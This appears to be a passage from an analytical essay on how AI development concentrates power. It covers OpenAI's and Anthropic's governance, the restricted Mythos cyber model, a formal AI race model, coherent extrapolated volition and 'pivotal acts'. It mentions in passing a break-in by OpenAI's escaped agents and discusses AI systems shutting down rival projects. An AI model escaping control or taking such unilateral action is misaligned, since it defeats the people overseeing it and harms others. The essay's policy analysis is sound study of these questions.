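The disputes that preceded Anthropic's founding concerned other countries as well as other companies. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* relays a New Yorker report that OpenAI's leaders discussed playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps in a bidding war. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, described the idea as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation would have to pay because not paying would be dangerous.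 OpenAI denies taking any such plan seriously and says people discussed ways to encourage cooperation between nations.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026), which relays reporting by The Atlantic, describes a proposal involving American, Chinese and Russian access to future AGI. Such proposals reportedly deepened tensions before Dario Amodei, who led much of OpenAI's research, left the company.

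Giving several governments access has some merit, because if three rival powers have the same AI, none of them can use it to dominate the others. But a bidding war would have sold that protection to whoever could pay, and two of the three governments were autocracies. OpenAI would also have decided who could bid, giving a company a great deal of influence over states.

Amodei proposed that OpenAI be ready to give up the race. Tech Brew reports that his notes show him arguing for the "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's charter, which says that OpenAI would stop competing with another project and help it if that project came close to building AGI safely before OpenAI did. The clause was his top safety demand in 2019, when OpenAI was negotiating an investment from Microsoft.

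Trust between the two sides broke down. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes an account in which Altman told Amodei and his sister Daniela that a senior executive had accused them of plotting a coup. Daniela fetched the executive, who denied it, and Altman then denied having made the claim. Altman remembers accusing them only of "political behavior". In 2020 the Amodeis and several colleagues left to found Anthropic. Much of this story comes from Amodei's notes and from people who now run a competing company, and it makes that company look good. But the 2017 letter shows that other colleagues also had doubts about Altman years before Anthropic existed.

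### The attempt to remove Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, which it had the power to do without asking any investor. Sutskever, who had resisted Musk's control six years earlier, had told three board members that Altman was not the person who should have the "finger on the button for AGI", according to an Atlantic article relayed in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* The board had also found that Altman had not been forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the company's rules for reviewing the safety of new models.

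More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Sutskever, who by then regretted his part in removing Altman, signed it too. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

The board handled the dismissal badly. It told the public and its own staff very little about its reasons, and a law firm later concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Many employees also had a financial stake in the outcome, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares. Even so, the board had complete legal authority but could not use it against a chief executive whom the staff and the main supplier of computing power wanted to keep.

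### Two ways to read this history

On a favourable reading, safety-minded people put more careful and more generous actors in front than would otherwise have been there. In 2015 Google had most of the best researchers and far more computing power than anyone else. Eleven years later it has two strong rivals, one of which accepted government punishment rather than let the military use its AI for mass surveillance. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of a new model in autumn 2026 after it failed the company's own safety tests. Amodei has called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman has backed him.

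On the unfavourable reading, people who considered the AI race dangerous added competitors, talent and money to it, and ended up among the few with influence. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the company's November 2026 share sale will leave it with about $117 billion, most of it intended for computing power. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's filing that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. Mowshowitz adds that the company won't slow down alone.

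Both readings can be partly right. Development is less concentrated than Google's position in 2015 might have led us to expect, and customers and governments can choose among three leading developers. But a very small group still decides what advanced AI will be like, and many of the people in charge of the three developers read the same books, took money from the same donors and once worked together.

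Evidence about timing would help to decide between the two readings. If Google's internal budgets and release plans from 2015 to 2022 showed that it was heading for similar models at a similar pace, OpenAI did less to speed up the race than critics think. The unfavourable reading would be much stronger if they showed that Google was content to keep its language models in the laboratory until ChatGPT forced it to respond. It would also help to know what rivals copied. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within eight months. The favourable reading holds only if such policies led companies to make less profitable decisions than they otherwise would have. A record of the launches each company delayed or cancelled, and what this cost, would be better evidence of that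 than the policies themselves.

Even with good records, it might be impossible to tell whether a careful developer helped by joining the race, because nobody can estimate the effect of competition on the chance of alignment to within five percentage points. Suppose that one careless developer has a 30% chance of aligning its AI. A careful developer then enters, with a 60% chance of aligning its own AI and a 40% chance of finishing first. If nothing else changed, the chance that the winner's AI is aligned would rise from 30% to 42%. But a closer race leaves both developers less time for safety work. If this lowers each developer's chance of alignment by 10 percentage points, the overall chance is 32%, still slightly better than before. If it lowers each by 15 points, the overall chance is 27%, and the careful developer has made things worse by taking part.

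Individual decisions also affected who is in front. Musk has described Sutskever as the "linchpin" of OpenAI's success. Musk and Hassabis both tried to recruit him in 2015, and he "went back and forth", according to the interview that Fortune (2023) quotes. If Sutskever had stayed at Google, OpenAI might have been a minor laboratory and Google might have been even further ahead. Anthropic might then not have existed, or its founders might have started something similar elsewhere. Each developer's existence also depended on the earlier ones, so we can't remove one and assume the others would have behaved as they did.

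### What happened to OpenAI's promises

OpenAI's 2018 charter includes a merge-and-assist clause, which commits it to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Based on the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts and Anthropic's recent test scores, that condition was arguably close to being met by late 2026. But OpenAI decides which projects qualify, and it was still competing with Anthropic and Google in December.

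OpenAI's legal form has changed more. The 2019 structure capped investors' returns, and Altman told Musk in 2022 that it also let the board cancel all equity if safety required it. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this structure with a for-profit corporation that has ordinary shares. *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026) says a nonprofit foundation controls the corporation "at least on paper". The foundation still has formal authority over the company's directors, but after 2023 any board would think hard before using such authority against a popular chief executive.

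OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligence. According to *Sam Altman and OpenAI*, an unsigned summary of press reporting, the team got 1% to 2%, often on old hardware, before the company dissolved it. A company can easily break this kind of promise because outsiders can't see how it divides up its chips.

### Amodei's warning and Anthropic's trust

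Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described companies like his own as a danger. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) writes that "humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". He imagines advanced AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks who might misuse it. After authoritarian governments, he puts AI companies in the "next tier of risk", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). They control the data centres, train the models and know best how to use them, and some have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. He writes that they could "use their AI products to brainwash their massive consumer user base", and concludes that their governance deserves a lot of scrutiny.

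Magee also quotes Amodei as saying that AI may be only one or two years from building its own successor without human help. If so, little time is left for this scrutiny. Fortune (2026) reports that in February he told an interviewer that power had become concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident". The growth may have surprised him, but in 2015 OpenAI's founders were planning to be first, and Anthropic's founders later chose to build a competitor.

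Anthropic's main answer to the problem is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who hold no shares for their own profit and elect most of the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, called it "a kind of modest experiment". To protect investors, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

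Power at Anthropic is now divided among several classes of shares, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Zinner's account of the final terms.

| Holder | Class of share | Power |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | T | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| The seven co-founders, acting together | F | Casts 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors |
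| Ordinary investors | A | Cast the other 49.9% |
| Business partners, including Amazon and Google | N | No vote on general matters |
| Employees other than the co-founders | E | Vote on a few specified matters |

This protects Anthropic from its investors very well. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company and can't vote those shares, although suppliers have other rights through their contracts. It does less to protect the public from Anthropic, because the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so they mainly choose directors and give advice.

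Even the trust's majority on the board is less secure than it looks. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch coverage, explains that the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for one of its four seats and let the staff decide. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The founders and the trust can therefore each count on three seats, and employees may decide the seventh. Mowshowitz similarly concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

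For much of 2026 the trust didn't use all its power. One of its directors resigned in May, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. The agreement governing the trust was also still secret then, so outsiders couldn't check how shareholders might change or dissolve it.

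The first five trustees included Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson, who came from the effective altruism movement. In October 2026 there were four: a global health executive, a national security expert, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the group looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. That may help spread influence, since these trustees are less likely to share the founders' assumptions, but they may also find it harder to tell when the founders are wrong about a technical danger. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that another trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become an Anthropic executive. Nothing suggests that he was lenient as a trustee, but trustees who might want a job at the company have a reason to stay on good terms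 with it.

OpenAI's board failed its one serious test. Anthropic's trust has not yet been tested in public. It has never visibly removed a director or opposed the founders on an important decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether the trustees agree with management or are afraid to oppose it.

### Staff as an internal check

During the 2017 negotiation, Musk told Sutskever and Brockman that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, arguing that once OpenAI was on track to build AGI, the company would matter much more than any individual. Leaving, or threatening to leave, has had mixed results so far. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, another unsigned summary, says the plan to play countries against one another ended because employees threatened to quit. In 2020 a group of dissenters left and built a company that now rivals OpenAI. But in 2023 the staff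 threatened to quit to defeat a board that was trying to hold the chief executive to account.

Staff can restrain a company only when most of them oppose a decision, and they tend to oppose decisions that threaten their work, friends or shares. Those who object on safety grounds are usually a minority. *OpenAI 2024-2025* lists the senior people who left OpenAI in about two years, including its chief scientist, chief technology officer and the heads of three teams working on alignment or preparing for AGI. Each departure may have warned the public, but it also left fewer people inside to object the next time.

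Employees who object can put their jobs or wealth at risk. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for what it called a leak. He said a memo he had sent to the board about weak security was part of the reason. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, resigned the same month and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He believed he was giving up shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not enforce such agreements, and he kept the shares.

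David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026. Constantin reports that Robinson thought the company had thrived on trial and error, but that this was no longer good enough. He thought it should learn from nuclear power plants, where several layers of protection keep one mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security and working more with outside testers. Robinson's essay gave the public an insider's judgement that no regulator had supplied. It is hard to tell whether the essay changed any decision, because OpenAI shelved its new model the same week after it failed tests.

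Once AI does the research, employees' threats to resign lose most of their force. If OpenAI had been able to run without its 770 employees in November 2023, their letter threatening to resign would have given them little leverage, and the board might have won. Automation strengthens whoever controls the models and the computers when a dispute begins. That could be a careful board, but it is more likely to be the chief executive who runs the company every day.

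Anthropic's employees have a legal right to settle a dispute over one board seat, which is more durable than influence that depends on the company needing their work. But they can use it only if the nominating committee rejects the trust's choice, so they can't start a challenge themselves. The company's managers also decide whom to hire and keep, so if automation reduced the staff from thousands to a few dozen, the managers would have chosen nearly every voter.

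## Do safety measures spread influence or concentrate it?

Most safety measures concentrate influence, because they work by letting fewer people use advanced AI or fewer developers build it. Holding back a dangerous model keeps it from criminals, but also from nearly everyone else. How much this matters depends on who chooses the exceptions and how long the restriction lasts. Some measures, such as outside audits, reduce danger without shutting anyone out, though they can't deal with every danger.

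### Who got Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting security holes. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, so it gave the model to defenders first, hoping they would fix their software before attackers had anything similar.

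Eleven organisations, all American, joined Anthropic at the launch, including Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the bank JPMorganChase and several security companies. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

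This is a sensible way to choose if the aim is to prevent as much harm as possible, but it favours organisations that are already powerful. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The roughly 200 it had chosen were at most 0.1% of that number.

People without access still benefited, because the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June and anyone who installs the fixes is safer. Glasswing spread protection widely, but a single company decided who could use the model.

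European officials were unhappy with this arrangement. They feared that Mythos would expose weaknesses in the region's banks, according to Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*. In May, Anthropic turned down a European Parliament session on the subject because of the short notice. OpenAI then offered the European Commission a model with similar abilities (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). In early June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Glasswing.

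Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a public model with safeguards against misuse, and Mythos 5, a stronger cyber model for vetted partners. On 12 June the American government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both, including that of the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the technique had found only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

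Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reports that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview, while ENISA had none. Two weeks after the order, Commerce Secretary Lutnick let a small group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, according to Constantin's *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (2026). The public got Fable 5 back from about 1 July. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) quotes the Commission as confirming that day that ENISA's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access".

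Within ten weeks of the launch, the decision about who could use the model had passed from a company to the American government, and nationality had become more important than need. Neither the company nor the government had to answer to the Europeans who depended on the decision.

Access has since widened. Anthropic now sells the same underlying model in two forms, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which blocks or limits risky requests, while vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.2. This concentrates influence much less than holding back the whole model, because most people lose only the most dangerous uses. But Anthropic still decides which uses those are and who counts as vetted.

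### How long the head start lasted

A restriction that gives defenders a few months and then ends is easier to justify than a permanent one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests and found that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

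AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on simulated attacks against company networks. Mythos Preview completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI therefore had a weaker but roughly comparable model almost at once, so Anthropic was never the only company with such a model.

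The ability took longer to reach the public. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored 84.5% on a test of reproducing known security flaws. It outscored Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), though both did better on a harder test of turning flaws into working attacks. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. So less than five months after Glasswing began, anyone with enough chips could run a model with roughly the cyber abilities of the spring's leading systems, though perhaps not quite those of Mythos Preview.

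By then the vetted users had moved on to better models. On a test of complete cyberattacks, Mythos Preview succeeded 29% of the time and Mythos 5.2 succeeded 76%. Each restriction may be temporary, but if developers keep restricting their newest models, the same few organisations stay ahead. In an intelligence explosion, being a few months behind them could leave everyone else with no useful defence.

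### Closed weights, secrecy and licences

A developer that keeps a model's weights closed can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. AISI points out that the developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

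But a developer that can cut off criminals can also cut off everyone else, as Fable's customers found out in June. Nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's escaped agents because safeguards prevented American models from helping. Open models are also cheaper. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. Open weights therefore most benefit people, including some criminals, who have little money or can't rely on an American company.

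Developers can secure a model's weights against spies and criminals without hiding what the model can do from the public. If security also means hiding the model's abilities, only a handful of insiders can judge the danger. Developers in a race have reasons to do both, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that this secrecy makes public debate about the risks harder.

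A government that can stop careless developers through licensing also has power over careful ones. The June order worked much like a licensing system without published rules. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. The company called the order a misunderstanding, but it was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time. When officials don't publish their reasons, outsiders can't tell whether they made a decision for safety or as a reprisal.

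Even fair licences can help large companies. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. A government could exempt small developers, which would work as long as they couldn't afford to train dangerous models.

### Why more rivals can mean less caution

The usual argument for having fewer developers is that competition makes them careless. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned this argument into a simple model in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

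Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all of them choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth se, so the team gains seε/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

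$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by being careless. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners, so teams can afford to be careful.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with µ set at 2, so dropping every precaution is worth half the full range of capability.

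| Teams | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three, enmity 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Five, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Three, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| Five, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams makes a disaster more likely in every column. The most surprising result is that giving teams more information about capabilities does too. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the winner's safety is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a close rival has to cut corners to stay in front. This result is worrying because the leading AI developers are only months apart and publish their test scores.

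The rule about the number of teams has an exception when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

An experiment with human players supports the idea that competition makes people careless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate rewards, but added to the player's own risk over time. The results suggest that people chose unsafe development partly because of their opponent's choices and a fear of falling behind, not just because they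 liked taking risks. Real developers may have even less reason to be careful, because much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on other people.

The model assumes that the first AI determines the whole outcome, so it is more relevant to a sudden jump than to gradual progress. It also assumes that teams know how dangerous their choices are and that any team willing to go more slowly can make its AI completely safe. If nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, even a patient team with no rivals could cause a disaster.

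The model's main problem for the question of influence is that it counts only disasters. An AI that works perfectly and makes its owner a dictator counts as a complete success for the winning team, and the calculation leaves out the people who lose their say. So when the model's results favour fewer teams, they don't account for the main drawback, which is that fewer people have influence.

### A single central project

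Armstrong and colleagues thought the most useful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge. If all the teams merged, the single remaining project would have no rival to beat and so no competitive reason to cut corners. But whoever ran it would control the capability, and nobody else would have AI good enough to check their work.

Merging may not reduce the danger if it makes the remaining teams more hostile. In the table, three teams with enmity of 0.5 are at least as safe as two teams with enmity of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 25% with three teams and 33% with two. A government that merged its companies to beat a foreign rival could easily turn the first situation into the second. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race.

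An international project would avoid this problem, but it would have to include or stop everyone else. A 2020 survey found 72 projects working towards AGI in 37 countries, and several of them dismissed concerns about safety. Most of these projects probably have far too few chips to compete today. But as chips and methods improve, more projects could train dangerous models, and the international project would need more power over other people's computers to prevent it.

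### Do these measures serve the people who propose them?

In 2024 Richard Ngo argued that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its strategies tend to increase its power, whatever its members' motives. Its members raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, prefer to hire people who share their worries, and try to keep research and model weights from being published. He accepted that nobody can achieve much without gaining some power. But he thought the safety community did more of this than most advocacy groups, because its members feel great urgency, care a lot about results and focus on persuading elites.

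Ngo's main warning was that people resist others' attempts to gain power, even when the arguments for them are good. This resistance is reasonable, because outsiders can't see motives and people often invent noble reasons for taking control. He cited the open-source AI movement as an example. He expected that as AI became more important, people who are very good at winning power struggles would get involved, and that plans that depended on gaining power would become riskier. He recommended informing the public and building safeguards against concentrated power. He also thought it was becoming more important for decision-makers to be competent and less important for them to be already worried about AI.

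The Mythos affair fits his account quite well. Anthropic restricted a dangerous model for good reasons, European officials demanded access, a competitor offered them an alternative, and then the American government took control of the decision.

One objection to Ngo is that he worked at OpenAI when he wrote this, and OpenAI was seeking far more power than any safety group. He thought people already understood that AI companies seek power. Another objection is that a movement which avoids power leaves the decisions to people who take the danger less seriously. That is a good reason to seek some influence, but a weaker reason to support measures that leave the final decision with the movement's own members or employers.

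Critics of the leading developers go further than Ngo and argue that talk of danger is good for business, because it makes a company's products sound impressive and encourages rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. These critics can point to Glasswing. Its launch partners included Amazon and Google, which together own 28% of Anthropic. Its free credits also introduced big organisations to a model that would later cost them $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

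Some sceptics also said that Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos could do. Epoch AI found that its ability to build attacks really was a large advance. The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but this could be because the organisations spent more looking for them. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

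There are other replies to the charge. Anthropic gave up sales by holding the model back, and the partners it helped included Google, one of its closest competitors. *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger* (Crosman, 2026) reports that Fable came back with extra safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. A company that wanted only to sell more would be unlikely to add them. Even if Anthropic profits from a warning, the warning can still be true.

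Whether the company would accept an equally safe arrangement that gave it less control is a better test than its motive. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might ideally run this kind of work in the medium term, but eight months later it was still running the verification programmes itself.

### Safety without fewer developers

In the race model, the danger comes from low safety, and merging teams is just one way to raise safety. Suppose five teams have an enmity of 1, no team knows any team's capability, even its own, and inspectors can make them all keep their safety level, s, at 0.9. The chance of disaster falls from 60% to 10%. All five teams stay in the race, and because they give up the same amount of speed, each still has a one-in-five chance of winning.

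To be effective, inspectors would need to see the developers' best models and be able to stop a release or an internal use. They would gain influence too, but much less than the head of a central project, because they could block the use of a model but couldn't use it themselves. Having several inspectors in different countries would reduce the risk of one favouring its own side.

The model's result about knowledge is a problem for this approach, because close rivals may become more reckless if inspectors publish exactly how capable each developer's systems are. But Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements. One compromise is to let inspectors see everything and publish their conclusions about safety, but not details that would help rivals. METR's October review of Anthropic worked roughly like this, though the public had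 to take much of the evidence on trust.

Inspectors also need to see how developers use models internally. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally from February and discussed the model's cyber abilities with American officials, but it could choose whom to tell and when. If developers had to notify inspectors whenever they began using a much stronger model internally, several governments would have time to prepare without any of them receiving the model. Those governments would also find out if one developer was pulling far ahead, which they could not learn from released products.

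Audits do less to stop people from misusing a model that works as intended. If a model can hack into hospitals' computers, an inspector's report won't stop a criminal who has downloaded it. Someone has to restrict access to abilities like that, at least until defenders are ready, and the restriction will favour whoever gets access first. Developers could limit that advantage by publishing the criteria for access, letting an outside body hear appeals, and ending the restriction on a set date unless that body renews it.

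## If the people in front mean well, does concentration still matter?

Concentration matters even if the people in front mean well. A kind leader can be wrong about what is good, can change after years of getting their own way, or can die and leave the AI to someone worse. The best case for trusting such a leader is that they could use AI to carry out everyone's wishes instead of their own. One of the first people to worry about AI risk proposed a way to do this more than twenty years ago.

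### Acting on what everyone would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested building a superintelligence that would do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A follows his instructions but doesn't help him.

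Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies the same idea to the whole species. The AI would work out what each living person would want after learning more and thinking longer, then act where those wishes agree. A strong, settled wish of 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused wish of 60%. If people would prefer some other system on reflection, the AI would build that system and let it replace CEV.

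Yudkowsky included everyone partly out of fairness. He called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He also wanted to give people less reason to fight over who builds the first superintelligence. If al-Qaeda were building it and sincerely wanted advice on avoiding a terrible mistake, he would tell them to include the whole world. They would have to give him the same advice, because he would never agree to include only Muslims.

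A reader of Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the CEV proposal, doubted that equal shares of influence would prevent conflict. Equal shares would massively reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved in AI. This is a serious problem because CEV most needs the cooperation of these people, who have the most to lose from it.

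Including everyone in a negotiation doesn't guarantee everyone a fair share. Thomas Cederborg, whose objection Yudkowsky accepted in 2023, considered a negotiation in which a random person becomes dictator if the talks fail. Suppose 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and that for the other 99% a good future is worth 1 and this hell is worth −100. The expected value of failed talks for the 99% is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would do better to give the 1% all the world's resources in return for not creating the hell. Arbital now treats this as a decisive reason not to use a random dictator as the starting point for negotiation.

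The builders would keep some power too. Yudkowsky thought they might appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the result and either approve it or switch the AI off, but they could not adjust the result to suit themselves. He worried that most people might be selfish even on reflection, and might vote to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. Arbital suggests letting the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors veto such an outcome. This precaution is sensible, but it would give a few contributors a great deal of influence over humanity's future.

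Yudkowsky writes that, in ordinary life, nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following someone's true wishes while that person protests. He thinks an AI could be reliable enough to justify such a claim. But someone would have to decide that it was reliable enough, and almost nobody else could check the calculation, so people might get a future they liked without having had any influence over it.

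### Sharing the benefits

Bostrom's common good principle holds that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. The Asilomar principles, which AI researchers drew up at a conference in 2017, include a version that adds "rather than one state or organization". *AI for the Common Good?!* (2018) objects that these principles never define the shared ideals or explain how to settle conflicts between them. A ruler who made everyone rich without consulting anyone could therefore claim to have followed them.

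Such generosity might cost a ruler very little. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, which summarises a paper by Bostrom and two colleagues, suggests that 0.00001% of a future economy's output might be enough to give every human an income of $40,000. For today's population, that economy would have to be about 30 million times as large as the present one. Even if output grew only a thousandfold, the payments would use about 0.3% of it.

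This is the strongest reason to think that most people could live well under a fairly decent ruler, who would not need to be exceptionally generous to give up 0.3%. The notes also argue that everyone deserves a share because everyone bears the risk of an AI catastrophe. That seems an equally good reason to give everyone a say in whether to take the risk, but a ruler would give up much more by sharing that decision than by sharing money.

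### Using a lead to stop everyone else

A well-meaning group that wanted to hand the future over to humanity might first have to stop somebody else from destroying it. AI safety researchers use the term "pivotal act" for an action that decisively improves humanity's chances. Arbital's *Pivotal act* gives the example of using a limited AI to copy fifty researchers into computers and run them 10,000 times faster, letting them do more than 800 years of work on alignment in a month. That would not interfere with other developers. The more controversial kind of pivotal act uses AI to shut down every other project that might build a dangerous AI. A group able to do this would have a decisive strategic advantage.

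Yudkowsky defends the need for such an act in *AGI ruin a list of lethalities*. He argues that if the first developer able to destroy the world holds back, five others will be able to two years later, and some will be less careful. Making a weak, safe AI doesn't help, because it can't stop the others. His usual example is an AI that burns all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it to show roughly how much power the task would take.

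The AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that unsafe AI could kill everyone and that the world must stop careless projects. But in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) he argues that planning a pivotal act does harm years before anyone can carry it out. A company with such a plan has to hire people who are willing to attack other companies' property. Outsiders won't trust it, and as it grows, its staff will start to suspect one another of disloyalty. If it gets ahead, it will feel pressure to act before rivals can defend themselves, perhaps with an AI it doesn't fully understand. Rivals who learn of the plan will fear for their safety and race harder.

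Critch also thinks the argument for pivotal acts assumes that one company has to do everything. He argues that a developer will probably have surprising AI before it has AGI, and can show it to influential outsiders who didn't believe such AI was possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate AI. He accepts that humanity may need emergency tools for destroying the hardware that a runaway AI is using, but he doesn't want AI developers to be the ones planning to build them.

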